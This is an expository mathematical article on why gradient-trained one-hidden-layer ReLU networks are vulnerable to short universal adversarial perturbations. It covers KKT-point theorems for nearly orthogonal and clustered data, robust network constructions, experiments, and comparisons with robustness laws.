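Random noise of the same length has little effect even on B. If each coordinate moves up or down by 0.283 at random, the contributions of the positive and negative neurons nearly cancel, and the output typically moves by about 0.14. Szegedy and colleagues found the same contrast between random noise and computed changes to the inputs of their digit classifiers.

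### Which of these networks can gradient flow reach?

Gradient flow cannot converge in direction to A, because at a KKT point on orthogonal inputs no neuron has a negative bias. For such inputs the formula for w_j gives

w_j·x_i = λ_i y_i v_j σ'_ij d.

The bias b_j cannot be negative. If it were, any example contributing to the neuron's parameters, meaning one with λ_i σ'_ij > 0, would satisfy w_j·x_i + b_j ≥ 0. Then w_j·x_i > 0, so y_i v_j would have to be positive. The sum b_j = Σ_i λ_i y_i v_j σ'_ij would therefore have no negative terms, which contradicts b_j being negative.

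B and C are KKT points if the network has no biases. Once the layers are balanced, and taking the slope at the kinks to be 0, the conditions hold with λ_i = 0.1 for every example in B and λ_i = √2/100 ≈ 0.014 in C. B's margin is only a seventh of C's, so B is another KKT point whose margin is far from the largest.

Results for a different loss suggest that training tends towards shared neurons. *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss and orthogonal inputs* (Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2022) proves that when the loss is the squared difference between output and label, gradient flow from a very small starting point reaches the smallest-norm fit, which is equivalent to a two-neuron network like C. But the result only holds if some neurons are initially active on all examples of a class, and with random starting weights, this requires a width exponential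 in the number of examples n.

*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (Town, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) covers much narrower networks, whose width can be as small as order log n. In the limit of small starting weights, gradient flow finds a network whose squared norm is, with high probability, of order √n and within a constant factor of the minimum. The paper uses inputs of norm 1, for which a network like B, with a neuron for every example, would have a squared norm of 2n. Gradient flow therefore makes examples share neurons heavily even when it doesn't arrive at C.

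If the biases are trainable, neither B nor C is a KKT point. The formula for b_j then requires a positive bias in each of their neurons, but all their biases are 0. Training the biases need not make the network more robust, however. Write S_+ for the sum of the first 50 coordinates of the input and S_− for the sum of the last 50, and consider

N(x) = max(0, 0.075·S_+ − 0.025·S_− + 0.25) − max(0, 0.075·S_− − 0.025·S_+ + 0.25).

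At a positive example, S_+ = 10 and S_− = 0, so the first neuron outputs 1 and the second is at its kink. With balanced layers, this network meets all the KKT conditions, including the one for the biases, with λ_i ≈ 0.0122 and slope 1/3 at the kinks. Its squared norm is ‖θ‖² = √6 ≈ 2.45, which gives it a larger margin than C. Near the training inputs, the boundary is the surface S_+ = S_−, again at distance 1. The network's positive biases enlarge the regions where its neurons are active, whereas A is robust because it shrinks those regions.

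Without biases, every KKT point on these data is fragile. By the formula for w_j·x_i, each negative neuron's weight vector is a sum of negative examples with non-negative coefficients, so every negative neuron is at its kink at every positive example. Adding δ·Σ_− x_l to a positive example then lowers the output by δ times the sum of |N(x_l)| over the 50 negative examples, which is at least 50δ. The original output is exactly 1, because an example with a larger output would have λ_i = 0, and then no neuron would respond to it. So δ = 1/50, which changes the input by a length of √2 ≈ 1.41, is enough to bring the output to 0.

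This argument assumes exactly orthogonal inputs and a network without biases, but real inputs are not exactly orthogonal and most trained networks have biases. Vardi and colleagues' general theorem does not require either condition, but it limits the number of training examples. For orthogonal inputs in 100 dimensions, it allows at most 33, so it does not cover the 100 examples used here.

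## What is proved for nearly orthogonal training points?

Vardi and colleagues prove two theorems about nearly orthogonal training inputs of norm √d. The first shows that some one-hidden-layer network fits such data and is √d-robust at every training input. The second shows that every KKT point of the margin problem is fragile if the training set is large, but not too large for the dimension. Gradient flow converges in direction to a KKT point once the loss is small enough, so on such training sets it cannot converge to the robust network.

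### A robust network exists

Suppose that the inner product of any two training inputs is at most a·d in absolute value, where a is a constant below 1 that does not depend on d. Vardi and colleagues build a network with one neuron for each of the m examples:

w_j = 2x_j / (d(1 − a)), b_j = −(1 + a)/(1 − a), v_j = y_j.

For a = 0 this is network A of the previous section. The pre-activation of neuron j, w_j·x + b_j, equals

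2/(1 − a) − (1 + a)/(1 − a) = 1

at the neuron's own example. At any other training input it is at most

2a/(1 − a) − (1 + a)/(1 − a) = −1.

Exactly one neuron is therefore active at each training input, and the output there is the correct label, +1 or −1.

Each weight vector has length 2/((1 − a)√d), so a change of length (1 − a)√d/4 moves every pre-activation by at most 1/2. This is too little to switch any neuron on or off, so the label does not flip. This is Theorem 3.1 of the paper. Its radius is conservative, because any change shorter than (1 − a)√d/2 still keeps the one active neuron's pre-activation above zero and the others' below zero.

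The condition on the inner products is mild. For 200 random inputs in d = 200 dimensions, the paper shows that the probability of any pair having an inner product above d/2 is at most about 4 in a million. Even if the number of random inputs grows like a fixed power of d, the condition holds with probability tending to 1 as d grows. So robust networks exist even when there are many more training points than dimensions.

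The robust networks need at least one neuron for each training example. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) suggests that roughly this many are necessary to fit the data without the output being steep anywhere. In high dimension, a fragile network can fit the data with far fewer. The paper proves the lower bound for robust ReLU networks up to a logarithmic factor.

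### Every KKT point is fragile

Write p for the largest absolute inner product between two different training inputs. The second result, Theorem 4.1, makes three assumptions about the data:

- every input has norm √d;
- each label belongs to at least a fraction c of the m examples;
- m ≤ (d + 1) / (3(p + 1)).

Let N be a network of any width whose parameters are a KKT point of the margin problem. Then there is a single vector

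z = η Σ_i y_i x_i, with η > 0 and ‖z‖ = O(√(d/(c²m))),

such that N(x_i − z) ≤ −1 for every positive example and N(x_i + z) ≥ 1 for every negative one. The original outputs turn out to be exactly 1 and −1, so each perturbed output is at least as far on the wrong side of zero as the original was on the right side.

The length of z is o(√d) when c²m grows without limit. If each label keeps a fixed share of the data, this only requires the number of examples to grow with d, however slowly. The assumption about the norm is mostly for convenience, and Vardi and colleagues expect inputs of roughly equal norm to suffice.

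The third assumption is the restrictive one. Combining the KKT formulas for w_j and b_j gives the pre-activation of neuron j at any input x:

w_j·x + b_j = Σ_i λ_i y_i v_j σ'_ij (x_i·x + 1),

where the 1 comes from the bias. At a training input x_r, the factor x_i·x_r + 1 equals d + 1 for i = r and is at most p + 1 in absolute value for every other i. The assumption says that m(p + 1) is at most a third of d + 1. An example's own factor is therefore at least three times as large as all the others put together.

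### All examples are margin examples

The proof first shows that y_i N(x_i) = 1 for every training example. It uses two totals for each example i:

P_i = Σ v_j² λ_i σ'_ij over the neurons with v_j > 0,

Q_i = Σ v_j² λ_i σ'_ij over the neurons with v_j < 0.

They measure how strongly example i contributes to the positive and to the negative neurons. Both are nonnegative and equal zero when λ_i = 0.

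Suppose some positive example had N(x_i) > 1. Then λ_i = 0, so the example's own term is missing from every neuron, and its output has to come entirely from the terms of other examples. Let α be the largest of all the P's and Q's. The other terms can supply at most m(p + 1)α, and so

α > 1/(m(p + 1)) ≥ 3/(d + 1).

Some example r must therefore contribute a great deal. We consider only the case α = P_r, since the case α = Q_r is the same with the signs exchanged. Because λ_r is positive, r is a margin example.

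If r has a positive label, its own term adds (d + 1)α to the output at x_r. The terms of other examples can remove at most m(p + 1)α through the positive neurons and the same amount through the negative ones. The factor 3 in the size condition keeps each of these reductions to at most (d + 1)α/3, so the output is at least (d + 1)α/3, which is more than 1. This is impossible because a margin example has an output of exactly 1.

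If r has a negative label, its own term pushes the positive neurons towards inactivity. A positive neuron can respond to x_r only if the other examples' terms outweigh that push. Summing this requirement over all positive neurons gives P_r ≤ α/3, which contradicts P_r = α. Therefore, no example can have an output beyond the margin.

### Moving along the perturbation

Let u = Σ_l y_l x_l, and consider a positive example x_i. The attack subtracts a multiple of u from it. For a positive neuron, the KKT formula for w_j gives

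w_j·u = v_j Σ_q λ_q σ'_qj (d + Σ_{l≠q} y_q y_l x_q·x_l) ≥ v_j (d − mp) Σ_q λ_q σ'_qj.

The term d is the inner product of an example with itself, and mp is the most that the other examples can subtract from it. This step uses near-orthogonality, since the size condition makes mp less than (d + 1)/3 and so keeps d − mp positive. Subtracting a multiple of u therefore never raises the pre-activation of a positive neuron, so these neurons cannot compensate for the attack. If the inputs were more strongly correlated, the other examples could outweigh d, and the same step might raise the pre-activations of some positive neurons.

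For a negative neuron, v_j < 0, so the inequality reverses. Subtracting ηu raises the neuron's pre-activation by at least η(d − mp)S_j, where S_j = |v_j| Σ_q λ_q σ'_qj. This increase alone doesn't guarantee a lower network output, because a neuron whose pre-activation goes from −3 to −2 still contributes nothing. Vardi and colleagues therefore split η into η₁ and η₂.

The first part brings the negative neurons to their threshold. If neuron j is inactive at x_i, then σ'_ij = 0, so the large term with the factor d + 1 is missing from its pre-activation. The remaining terms can push it no lower than −(p + 1)S_j. Choosing

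η₁ = (p + 1)/(d − mp)

is thus enough to bring every negative neuron to zero or above, however many there are.

From there on, any further rise in a negative neuron lowers the output. The second part of the step lowers it by at least η₂(d − mp) Σ_i Q_i. To know how large η₂ must be, the proof needs a lower bound on Σ_i Q_i, and the negative examples supply one. Each of them must have an output of −1, which only the negative neurons can produce. For a negative example i this requires

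1 ≤ (d + 1)Q_i + (p + 1) Σ_l Q_l.

There are at least cm negative examples. Adding the inequality over all of them and using the size condition gives

Σ_i Q_i ≥ cm / ((1 + c/3)(d + 1)).

The multipliers cannot all be tiny, in other words, because then the network would not fit the negative examples. With

η₂ = 2(1 + c/3)(d + 1) / (cm(d − mp)),

the second part lowers the output by at least 2, from 1 to −1 or below. For a negative example the same argument works with the signs exchanged, and adding the same vector raises the output from −1 to at least 1.

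What remains is the length of z = (η₁ + η₂)u. Since d − mp is roughly 2d/3 or more, η₁ + η₂ is at most of order 1/(cm). The squared length of u is at most md + m²p, which is of order md because the inputs are nearly orthogonal. The product is of order √(d/m)/c, and the paper's calculation gives

‖z‖ ≤ 18√2 · √(d/(c²m)).

The attack gets shorter as the number of training examples, m, increases, because the length of u grows only like √m while the multiple of u needed for the attack shrinks like 1/m.

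A result for a related network helps explain why u is an effective direction. A leaky ReLU has a small positive slope for negative inputs, where ReLU is flat. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* (2023) proves that, on nearly orthogonal data, every KKT point of a leaky ReLU network has the decision boundary of a linear classifier with weight vector Σ_i s_i y_i x_i, where the s_i are positive and all of the same order. This vector is close to a multiple of u, and the shortest way across a flat boundary is along the weight vector. The result does not carry over to ReLU, because the required degree of orthogonality increases without limit as the slope for negative inputs goes to zero. Theorem 4.1 shows that moving along u crosses the ReLU boundary quickly, but not that the boundary is flat.

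### Two cases, with numbers

Vardi and colleagues work out two cases, and in both, each label makes up a constant share of the data. In the first, all inner products between different inputs stay below a fixed constant as d grows. The size condition then allows m to be of order d, and the length of z stays bounded. On the same data, the robust network resists changes of order √d, so the gap between the size of these changes and the length of z grows without limit.

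In the second case, the inputs are random points on the sphere of radius √d. With high probability, p is at most of order √d·log d, so m can be of order √d/log d. The length of z is then of order √(√d·log d), or about d^(1/4) ignoring the logarithm, which is again much smaller than √d for large d.

The required size of d depends on the constants. The table uses the values of η₁ and η₂ from the proof, the largest training set that the size condition allows, and equal numbers of points with each label.

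| | Orthogonal inputs | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension d | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Largest inner product p | 0 | about 3,750 |
| Largest m under the size condition | 3,333 | about 88 |
| Length of z in the proof | 8.7 | about 800 |
| Guaranteed radius of the robust network | 25 | about 250 |

For orthogonal inputs, the theorem is informative at a realistic size. If an input has 10,000 coordinates of typical size 1, a change of length 8.7 spread evenly over them moves each coordinate by less than 0.09. The robust network tolerates changes nearly three times as long.

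For random inputs, even in a million dimensions, the perturbation from the proof is longer than the radius that Theorem 3.1 guarantees, so the two theorems together do not show that training picks a less robust network than necessary. With these constants, showing that would take more than a hundred million dimensions. The proof does not try to make its constants tight, so the true perturbation may be much shorter. But for random data at ordinary sizes, the evidence has to come from experiments.

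### Width, starting point and transfer

Neither the size condition nor the length of z depends on the number of neurons. This is because neurons enter the proof only through the totals P_i and Q_i, and the need to fit the data bounds these totals however many neurons the network has. Two neurons are enough to fit the data, since the size condition keeps m below d. A wider network could represent the robust solution, but that solution is not a KKT point, so extra width doesn't lead gradient flow to it.

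For a similar reason, the starting point doesn't matter. Different initial parameters may lead gradient flow to different KKT points, some with a much larger margin than others, but the theorem covers all of them.

The conclusion still depends on training getting far enough. *Feature Averaging* objects that such results start from a network that already classifies the whole training set correctly, and that they describe only the limit, which training may approach slowly. If training stops early, the network may be far from any KKT point, in which case Theorem 4.1 does not apply.

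The vector z is the same for every example, except that its sign depends on the label. Researchers call a single vector that flips the labels of many inputs a universal perturbation, and they had observed such vectors in practical networks before anyone proved that training produces them in this setting. Here universality follows from the KKT conditions, which make the weight vector of every positive neuron a non-negative combination of the vectors y_i x_i, and that of every negative neuron a non-positive one. A step along −u therefore lowers the input to the positive neurons and raises the input to the negative ones, whichever example it starts from.

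The vector z also does not depend on the trained network. One can compute u from the training set, and η from m, d, p and c, so an attacker would need the training data but no access to the network. The same z fools every one-hidden-layer ReLU network that gradient flow could converge to on these data. This transfer between networks is complete for the training inputs, while Szegedy and colleagues measured only partial transfer.

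The theorem explains transfer only between networks trained on the same examples. If two networks are trained on separate sets of random points, their vectors u are sums of unrelated inputs and will be nearly perpendicular, so the proof gives no reason to expect that an attack computed from one set would fool the network trained on the other.

### Larger training sets

Even for exactly orthogonal inputs, the size condition limits the training set to about a third as many examples as input dimensions. For MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, the limit would be 261 images, and the inner products between real images would lower it much further. Frei and colleagues add that networks often behave differently when there are fewer examples than dimensions. For instance, overfitting can be harmless in that setting even though it can be harmful in lower dimensions.

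Vardi and colleagues partly avoid the limit. The formulas for w_j and b_j include only margin examples, so the proof never uses the others. Corollary 4.1 therefore requires the three assumptions only for the margin examples. The full training set can be any size, and the other examples can lie close together and have any norm. However, the corollary guarantees only that z flips the margin examples.

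However, one can no longer check the assumptions before training. Frei and colleagues object that it is not clear in advance when the number of margin examples will be small enough. Part of the transfer result is also lost, because the vector z is now a sum over the margin examples, which may differ between two networks trained on the same data.

The corollary is also of limited use for clustered data. For m = 2 the size condition already requires p + 1 ≤ (d + 1)/6. Two inputs from the same tight cluster have an inner product close to d, so two margin examples in one cluster violate the condition. The corollary therefore applies to tight clusters only if each has at most one margin example, which the KKT conditions don't ensure.

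### Experiments beyond the size condition

Vardi and colleagues tested larger training sets. They drew inputs at random from the sphere of radius √d and gave each a random label, so the network could learn nothing that would generalize to new inputs. The dimension d ran from 100 to 1,000 in steps of 100. The number of examples was m = d^α, with α equal to 0.5, 0.8, 1, 1.2 or 1.5, which gives 32, 251, 1,000, 3,981 or 31,623 examples at d = 1,000. The network had 1,000 hidden neurons, and each experiment used five random seeds.

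They trained with the exponential loss in batches of 5,000 examples and stopped only when the loss fell below 10^(−30). For smaller training sets, this is ordinary gradient descent. When the loss is that small, every example has an output of about 69 or more on the correct side, and the gradients are so small that a fixed learning rate would make almost no progress. They therefore started with a learning rate of 10^(−5) and multiplied it by 1.1 every 100 steps. Training to such a small loss brings the network much closer to a KKT point than normal training would.

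Because no run reaches the limit exactly, they counted an example as being on the margin if its output was within 10% of the smallest output. They then summed y_i x_i over these examples and measured how far they had to move the examples along this direction to flip all their predicted labels at once. That distance is an upper limit on each margin example's distance to the decision boundary, since a shorter change in another direction might also flip its label.

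The length was far below √d in every setting and varied little between seeds. All examples were on the margin when m = √d, and at least 92% were in the larger training sets. A single short vector could therefore flip almost the whole training set.

The experiments go further beyond the theorem than the paper suggests. Vardi and colleagues describe α = 0.5 as the case the theorem covers. This is right for the growth rate, ignoring logarithms, but not for the actual numbers. In 1,000 dimensions, the inner product of two random inputs typically has size 32, and the largest among a handful of inputs is around 60. The size condition then allows only about five examples, while the smallest training set at that dimension had 32. All 32 were on the margin, which agrees with the first step of the proof but does not follow from it.

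The same results show that the corollary is of little use for random data. In 1,000 dimensions, it allows at most 333 margin examples, even if they are exactly orthogonal, but 92% of the 31,623 examples, or about 29,000, are on the margin. Some of these may count as margin examples only because of the 10% slack, but the slack is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

In the experiments with the largest training sets, the networks had 1,000 neurons for up to 31,623 examples, but Theorem 3.1 guarantees a robust network only if there is a neuron for every example. If robust fits need about one neuron per example, as *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* suggests, then a robust network of that width may not exist. The fragility could then come from the width rather than from which solution training finds.

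A second set of experiments avoids this problem. Vardi and colleagues set m = d and varied the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons. The perturbation had almost the same length at every width. At all the dimensions they tested, networks with 1,000 or more neurons had at least one neuron per example. These networks were therefore wide enough to represent the robust solution of Theorem 3.1, but training did not find it. This is the best evidence in the paper that the effect extends past the size condition, since m = d is at least three times the largest m the condition could allow.

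However, comparing the lengths with √d makes the networks look somewhat more fragile than they are, because no classifier can keep random inputs with opposite labels further than about 0.71√d from the boundary, which is half the typical distance between them. A tenfold range of dimensions is also narrow for telling growth rates apart, because √d only triples over it. The experiments show that the networks are fragile at these sizes, but they don't establish the exact growth rate.

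Vardi and colleagues conjecture that the size condition can be relaxed considerably, since they need it only for technical reasons. Frei and colleagues later relaxed it for clustered data. Their theorem limits the number of clusters instead of the number of examples, and the training set can grow faster than any fixed power of d. They call it a strict generalisation of Theorem 4.1, which it recovers when the clusters shrink to points. That is true of the growth rates, but their condition has a factor of 10 where the earlier one has 3, so it allows fewer clusters than Theorem 4.1 allows training points. For data without clusters, the conjecture appears to be open. Neither theorem covers random inputs with m = d, where the experiments show the effect clearly.

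## Does the vulnerability extend to new data that the network classifies well?

The theorem of Vardi and colleagues applies only to training inputs, and only when there are fewer of them than input dimensions. Attacks on new inputs matter more, and practical training sets often have more examples than input dimensions. Frei and colleagues remove both restrictions for data that come in clusters. They prove that if the training set includes examples from every cluster, the network at any KKT point of the margin problem labels nearly all new inputs correctly, but one short vector flips nearly all of those labels.

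### The data and the condition on the clusters

Each example comes from one of k equally likely clusters. Cluster q has a centre μ_q of norm √d and a label y_q, and both labels occur among the clusters. An example from cluster q is x = μ_q + ξ, where the noise ξ has d independent Gaussian coordinates with standard deviation σ ≤ 1. The noise vector has length about σ√d, so it is about as long as the centre when σ = 1 and has length about 1 when σ = 1/√d.

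Write p for the largest absolute inner product between two different centres, and let τ = 4σ√d·ln d. Assumption 2.2 of the paper requires

k(p + τ + 1) ≤ (d − τ + 1)/10.

The term τ allows for noise. With high probability, the inner product of two examples is at least d − τ if they come from the same cluster, and at most p + τ in absolute value if they come from different clusters. The condition therefore makes one inner product within a cluster about ten times as large as k inner products between clusters combined. It has the same form as the size condition for training points, but with the number of clusters in place of the number of examples.

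For exactly orthogonal centres (p = 0), the condition gives these limits:

| Dimension d | Noise σ | Largest number of clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1/√d | 26 |
| 10,000 | 1 | none |
| 1,000,000 | 1/√d | 1,777 |
| 100,000,000 | 1 | 13 |

At σ = 1, even two clusters, the minimum for two labels, need about 1.4 million dimensions, so the results for such wide clusters describe what happens as d grows, not networks of ordinary size. Random centres further lower the limits on the number of clusters. In 10,000 dimensions, their inner products are typically around 100, which allows only four or five clusters at σ = 1/√d.

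Much of this strictness comes from the proof. At d = 10,000 and σ = 1/√d, the inner product of a centre with a noise vector is typically about 1, but τ is about 37. This large allowance makes an unlucky training set extremely improbable. Networks trained on data that violate the condition may well behave the same way.

### Accuracy on new inputs

Theorem 3.1 requires at least k·ln²(d) training examples, which is about 2,200 for 26 clusters in 10,000 dimensions. The proof needs this minimum only to ensure that every cluster appears in the training set, and about 200 examples would achieve that with 99% probability. No method can be expected to label a cluster correctly without seeing an example from it, so the requirement is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

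The number of examples n also has an upper limit, but this limit grows faster than any fixed power of d. In 10,000 dimensions, if we accept a 1% chance of drawing a training set for which the guarantee fails, n can be as large as about 50 million, roughly 5,000 times the dimension. Every KKT point then mislabels fewer than one in a billion new inputs.

The width of the network does not matter here either. A network with many more parameters than examples could fit the training set but fail on new data, and Frei and colleagues cite earlier work in which this happens to ReLU networks trained by gradient descent. The KKT conditions rule out this failure on these clusters.

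### A robust network with one neuron per cluster

A network that resists attacks on these data needs only k neurons:

w_q = 4μ_q/d, b_q = −2, v_q = y_q.

Each neuron has a pre-activation of 2 at its own cluster's centre and, if the centres are orthogonal, −2 at every other centre. Noise changes these values only slightly when d is large, so with high probability the neuron for a new input's cluster is at 1 or above and all the others are at −1 or below. Each weight vector has length 4/√d, so by the same argument as for training points, no change to the input of length up to √d/8 turns any neuron on or off. The network is therefore √d-robust on new inputs, which is Theorem 4.1 of Frei and colleagues.

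In 10,000 dimensions the guaranteed radius is 12.5, but the true radius is larger. For tight clusters around orthogonal centres, the input must change by about 50 before the output reaches zero.

The number of neurons does not depend on the number of examples: 26 neurons are enough for 26 clusters, even with 50 million examples.

### One vector for almost every new input

Suppose each label belongs to at least a fraction c of the clusters, and let

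u = Σ_q y_q μ_q,

the sum of the positive centres minus the sum of the negative ones. Theorem 4.2 states that, with high probability over the training set, every KKT point has a vector z = ηu, with η > 0 and

‖z‖ = O(√(d/(c²k))),

that changes the label of nearly every new input. An attacker subtracts z from inputs in positive clusters and adds it to inputs in negative ones. If c stays fixed and the number of clusters grows with d, however slowly, the length of z is o(√d), so no KKT point is √d-robust.

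For example, suppose σ = 1, the centres are random and there are about √d clusters, ignoring logarithmic factors. Then z has length about d^(1/4). The noise in each input is much longer, with length √d, yet the network labels nearly all of these inputs correctly. The noise is harmless because its direction is random, so its component along u typically has size only σ, however long the noise vector is.

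The vector z depends on the cluster centres and not on the particular training set. So two networks trained on separate samples are vulnerable to the same z, and an attacker who can estimate the centres from other data of the same kind doesn't need access to either network or its training set.

### Why accuracy and fragility have the same cause

The proof uses the totals P_i and Q_i from the previous section, which measure how strongly example i contributes to the positive and negative neurons, respectively. Let P(q) and Q(q) be the sums of P_i and Q_i over all training examples in cluster q.

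The argument used for training points shows that none of these totals can be large. Suppose the largest, α, is P(r) for a positive cluster r. Cluster r then contains a margin example, whose output is exactly 1. Its own cluster adds at least (d − τ + 1)α to this output, and the other clusters can remove at most a fifth of that, so

α ≤ 1.25/(d − τ + 1).

The earlier argument also rules out a negative cluster r, and reversing the signs covers the Q's.

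Nor can P(q) be very small for a positive cluster, because the network must give each of its examples an output of at least 1, and only positive neurons can supply it. Other clusters can contribute at most 1/8 of this output. The rest has to come from the cluster itself, which gives

P(q) ≥ 0.875/(3d + τ + 1).

The same lower bound holds for Q(q) when q is a negative cluster. Together with the upper bound, this implies that the totals of any two clusters, each taken over the neurons that share its sign, differ by less than a factor of five. Individual examples within a cluster may still have very different weights, and some may have none. Unlike the proof for training points, Frei and colleagues' proof doesn't require every example to be a margin example.

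Applying these bounds to a new input x from a positive cluster r shows that the network classifies x correctly. The inner products of x with the training examples in r are close to d, and those with all other examples are small. Its own cluster contributes at least 7/8 · 5/16 ≈ 0.273 to the output. The other clusters can reduce the output by at most 1/8 through the positive neurons and by another 1/8 through the negative ones. This leaves an output of at least 0.023, which is positive. The bound is small because the calculation allows for the widest clusters. With a 9 instead of a 10 in Assumption 2.2, it would be negative.

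The same bounds show that the network is also fragile at new inputs. Every negative cluster has a substantial weight in the negative neurons, so a step along −u, which contains all the negative centres, raises the input to these neurons through all the negative clusters. Once the neurons are active, the output falls by an amount proportional to the sum of Q(q) over the negative clusters. There are at least ck negative clusters, each with Q(q) of order 1/d, so a step of −ηu lowers the output by at least order ηck. The output at a new input is at most 2, so an η of order 1/(ck) is enough to bring it to −1. Since u has length of order √(kd), z has length of order √(d/k)/c.

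One step needs a new argument. The attack must first bring inactive negative neurons to their threshold, so the proof must show that they are not too far below it at x. The earlier proof relied on the input's own term in the neuron's weight vector, but a new input has no such term. Frei and colleagues instead compare x with training examples from the same cluster, which differ from it only by noise. If a negative neuron were far below its threshold at x, it would be inactive on all of those examples too. The whole cluster would then drop out of the neuron's weight vector, and the remaining clusters are too weak to push the neuron that far down.

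### A linear classifier and the nearest-neighbour rule

Frei and colleagues explain the size of the perturbation with the linear classifier w·x, where w = u/d. With orthogonal centres, its output at every centre equals the label, +1 or −1. Since w has length √(k/d), the boundary is at distance √(d/k) from each centre. Adding a cluster makes w longer but leaves the outputs at the other centres unchanged, so those centres end up closer to the boundary. Near a given centre, the linear classifier responds to changes along all k cluster directions, whereas the robust network responds to changes along only one. Theorem 4.2 shows that every KKT point shares the linear classifier's weakness.

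The nearest-neighbour rule gives an input the label of the closest training example. At σ = 1/√d, examples from the same cluster are about √2 apart, while those from different orthogonal clusters are about √(2d) apart. The rule therefore labels new inputs correctly, and flipping a label takes a change of about half the distance between clusters. The rule remains robust even at σ = 1, where the squared distance is about 2d within a cluster and 4d between clusters. An input then has to move about √d/2 before an example from another cluster becomes its nearest neighbour. The training set therefore contains enough information for a very simple rule to classify robustly.

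The table below gives the distances for 26 orthogonal clusters in 10,000 dimensions, half with each label. The first three rows are for σ = 1/√d and omit small corrections from the noise.

| Classifier | Distance from an input to the boundary |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | about 70 |
| Robust network with 26 neurons | about 50 (output reaches 0) |
| Linear classifier u/d | about 20 |
| Any KKT point without biases, noise-free clusters | at most 28 |

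The last row comes from the argument for orthogonal inputs in the section on larger margins. That argument bounds the distance by √(2d/k) when the classes have equal numbers of clusters.

The general proof gives a much weaker bound. With its explicit constants, z has a length of about 450 for these 26 clusters, more than three times the distance between two centres. The bound is useless at this size, because moving an input to a cluster with the other label takes a smaller change. Making z shorter than √d/8, the radius that the robust network is guaranteed to resist, requires about 34,000 clusters and more than 20 million dimensions. Part of the extra length comes from allowing squared input norms of up to 3d, which only wide clusters need. The theorem establishes how the perturbation scales, but the bias-free calculation is better evidence that the gap already exists at moderate sizes, though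 it covers only the simplest case.

### Why the number of clusters matters and the width does not

Extra neurons only split the same totals into smaller shares, as they did for training points, and so do extra examples in a cluster, so neither changes how fast the output falls along u. Doubling the number of clusters adds directions to which the output is sensitive and shortens the perturbation by a factor of about √2.

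This seems at odds with evidence that larger networks can be more robust. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound on the size of any network that fits noisy data smoothly. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the steepest rate at which its output can change. For n examples with inputs of norm about 1, any function that fits the labels more closely than their noise level must have a Lipschitz constant of at least order

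√(nd / number of parameters),

up to logarithmic factors. About n parameters are enough to fit n examples, but keeping the Lipschitz constant bounded takes about nd. For inputs of norm 1, a bounded Lipschitz constant with outputs of size 1 corresponds to √d-robustness on the scale used here.

Their proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of distributions such as the uniform one on a high-dimensional sphere, where a smooth function stays close to its average on almost all inputs. So if a function with Lipschitz constant L takes two clearly different values, at least one of them occurs on a share of inputs smaller than about e^(−d/L²). If the labels are random, the chance that one fixed function of this kind fits all n of them is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A family of functions with p parameters behaves roughly like a finite set whose size is exponential in p, so p must be at least about nd/L²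 for any member of the family to fit the data.

Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with experiments on MNIST. Networks trained to resist attacks became both accurate and robust at between 200,000 and 3 million parameters, while their estimate from the law is 1 to 10 million. For ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, they estimate 10 to 100 billion parameters, about a hundred times more than the robustly trained networks of the time had. They call the comparison highly speculative because it depends on a guess about the effective dimension of the images. The requirement also depends on the distribution, and *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that nd parameters may not be necessary in general. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), later work extended laws of this kind from squared error to common classification losses.

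The law gives a necessary size, so a network that exceeds it can still be fragile. It also assumes noisy labels, which the clustered data do not have. The robust network with 26 neurons can fit 50 million examples with about 260,000 parameters, far fewer than nd, which would be 500 billion. Bubeck and Sellke note that without label noise, a small, smooth classifier with perfect accuracy might exist, so they suggest that a noise-free version of the law would have to consider how training works. Frei and colleagues study such a case, where a small robust network exists but gradient flow does not converge to it at any width.

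The two results are therefore compatible. The MNIST experiments used training designed to produce robust networks, and that training may have more robust solutions available in a larger network. Under gradient flow on the ordinary loss, extra neurons don't make the network more robust on these clusters.

### What the cluster model leaves out

Theorem 4.2 recovers the theorem for training points as σ goes to 0. In that limit, a training set that includes every cluster contains every possible input, so robustness on new inputs is the same as robustness on the training set. The training set can also contain many copies of the same point, which the earlier size condition excluded.

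The centres must be nearly orthogonal. With two clusters, p must be less than d/20, so the angle between the centres must be within about three degrees of a right angle. With 26 clusters, it must be within a quarter of a degree. The requirements on the norms and the noise are looser. Frei and colleagues expect centres of roughly equal norm to suffice, and note that the noise need not be Gaussian if its length and its component in any fixed direction are similarly limited.

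Each cluster also has a single label, with no labelling errors. A KKT point fits every training label, including wrong ones, and it's not clear how well such a network would do on new data. The theorems limit the number of examples for the same reason. In a training set exponentially large in d, a few examples would have enough noise to land near the centre of a cluster with the other label, which has much the same effect as label errors. Frei and colleagues believe that removing the limit would be difficult. The only useful guarantees they knew of for how nonlinear networks that fit wrong labels do on new data required fewer examples than dimensions.

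Another limitation is that the sign of u·x already gives the correct label for nearly every input, so the hidden neurons are needed for robustness on these data but not for accuracy. *Feature Averaging* also studies orthogonal centres, with noise at σ = 1. Frei and colleagues conjecture that their results hold for many more clusters, including data that no linear classifier can separate.

A proof of that conjecture may need a different attack. Suppose the positive clusters have centres μ and −μ, and the negative clusters have centres ν and −ν, with μ and ν orthogonal. No linear classifier separates these clusters. The centres of each class sum to zero, so u is zero and Theorem 4.2 gives no perturbation.

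## How do neurons come to point at class averages during training?

The KKT theorems apply to the end point of training, regardless of the path to it. On clustered data, they imply that the clusters of a class have similar total weights in the network, but they don't determine how the clusters are divided among individual neurons. When training starts from small weights, each neuron settles on a direction early, while it is still too small to affect the output.

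### Small weights turn before they grow

If all the weights are tiny, every output N(x_i) is close to zero. Under the exponential loss, every example then has a weight of about e⁰ = 1 in the gradient. Take one neuron with weight vector w, output weight v and no bias, and let

a(w) = Σ y_i x_i, summed over the examples with w·x_i > 0.

Gradient flow on the summed loss gives

dw/dt = v·a(w) and dv/dt = w·a(w).

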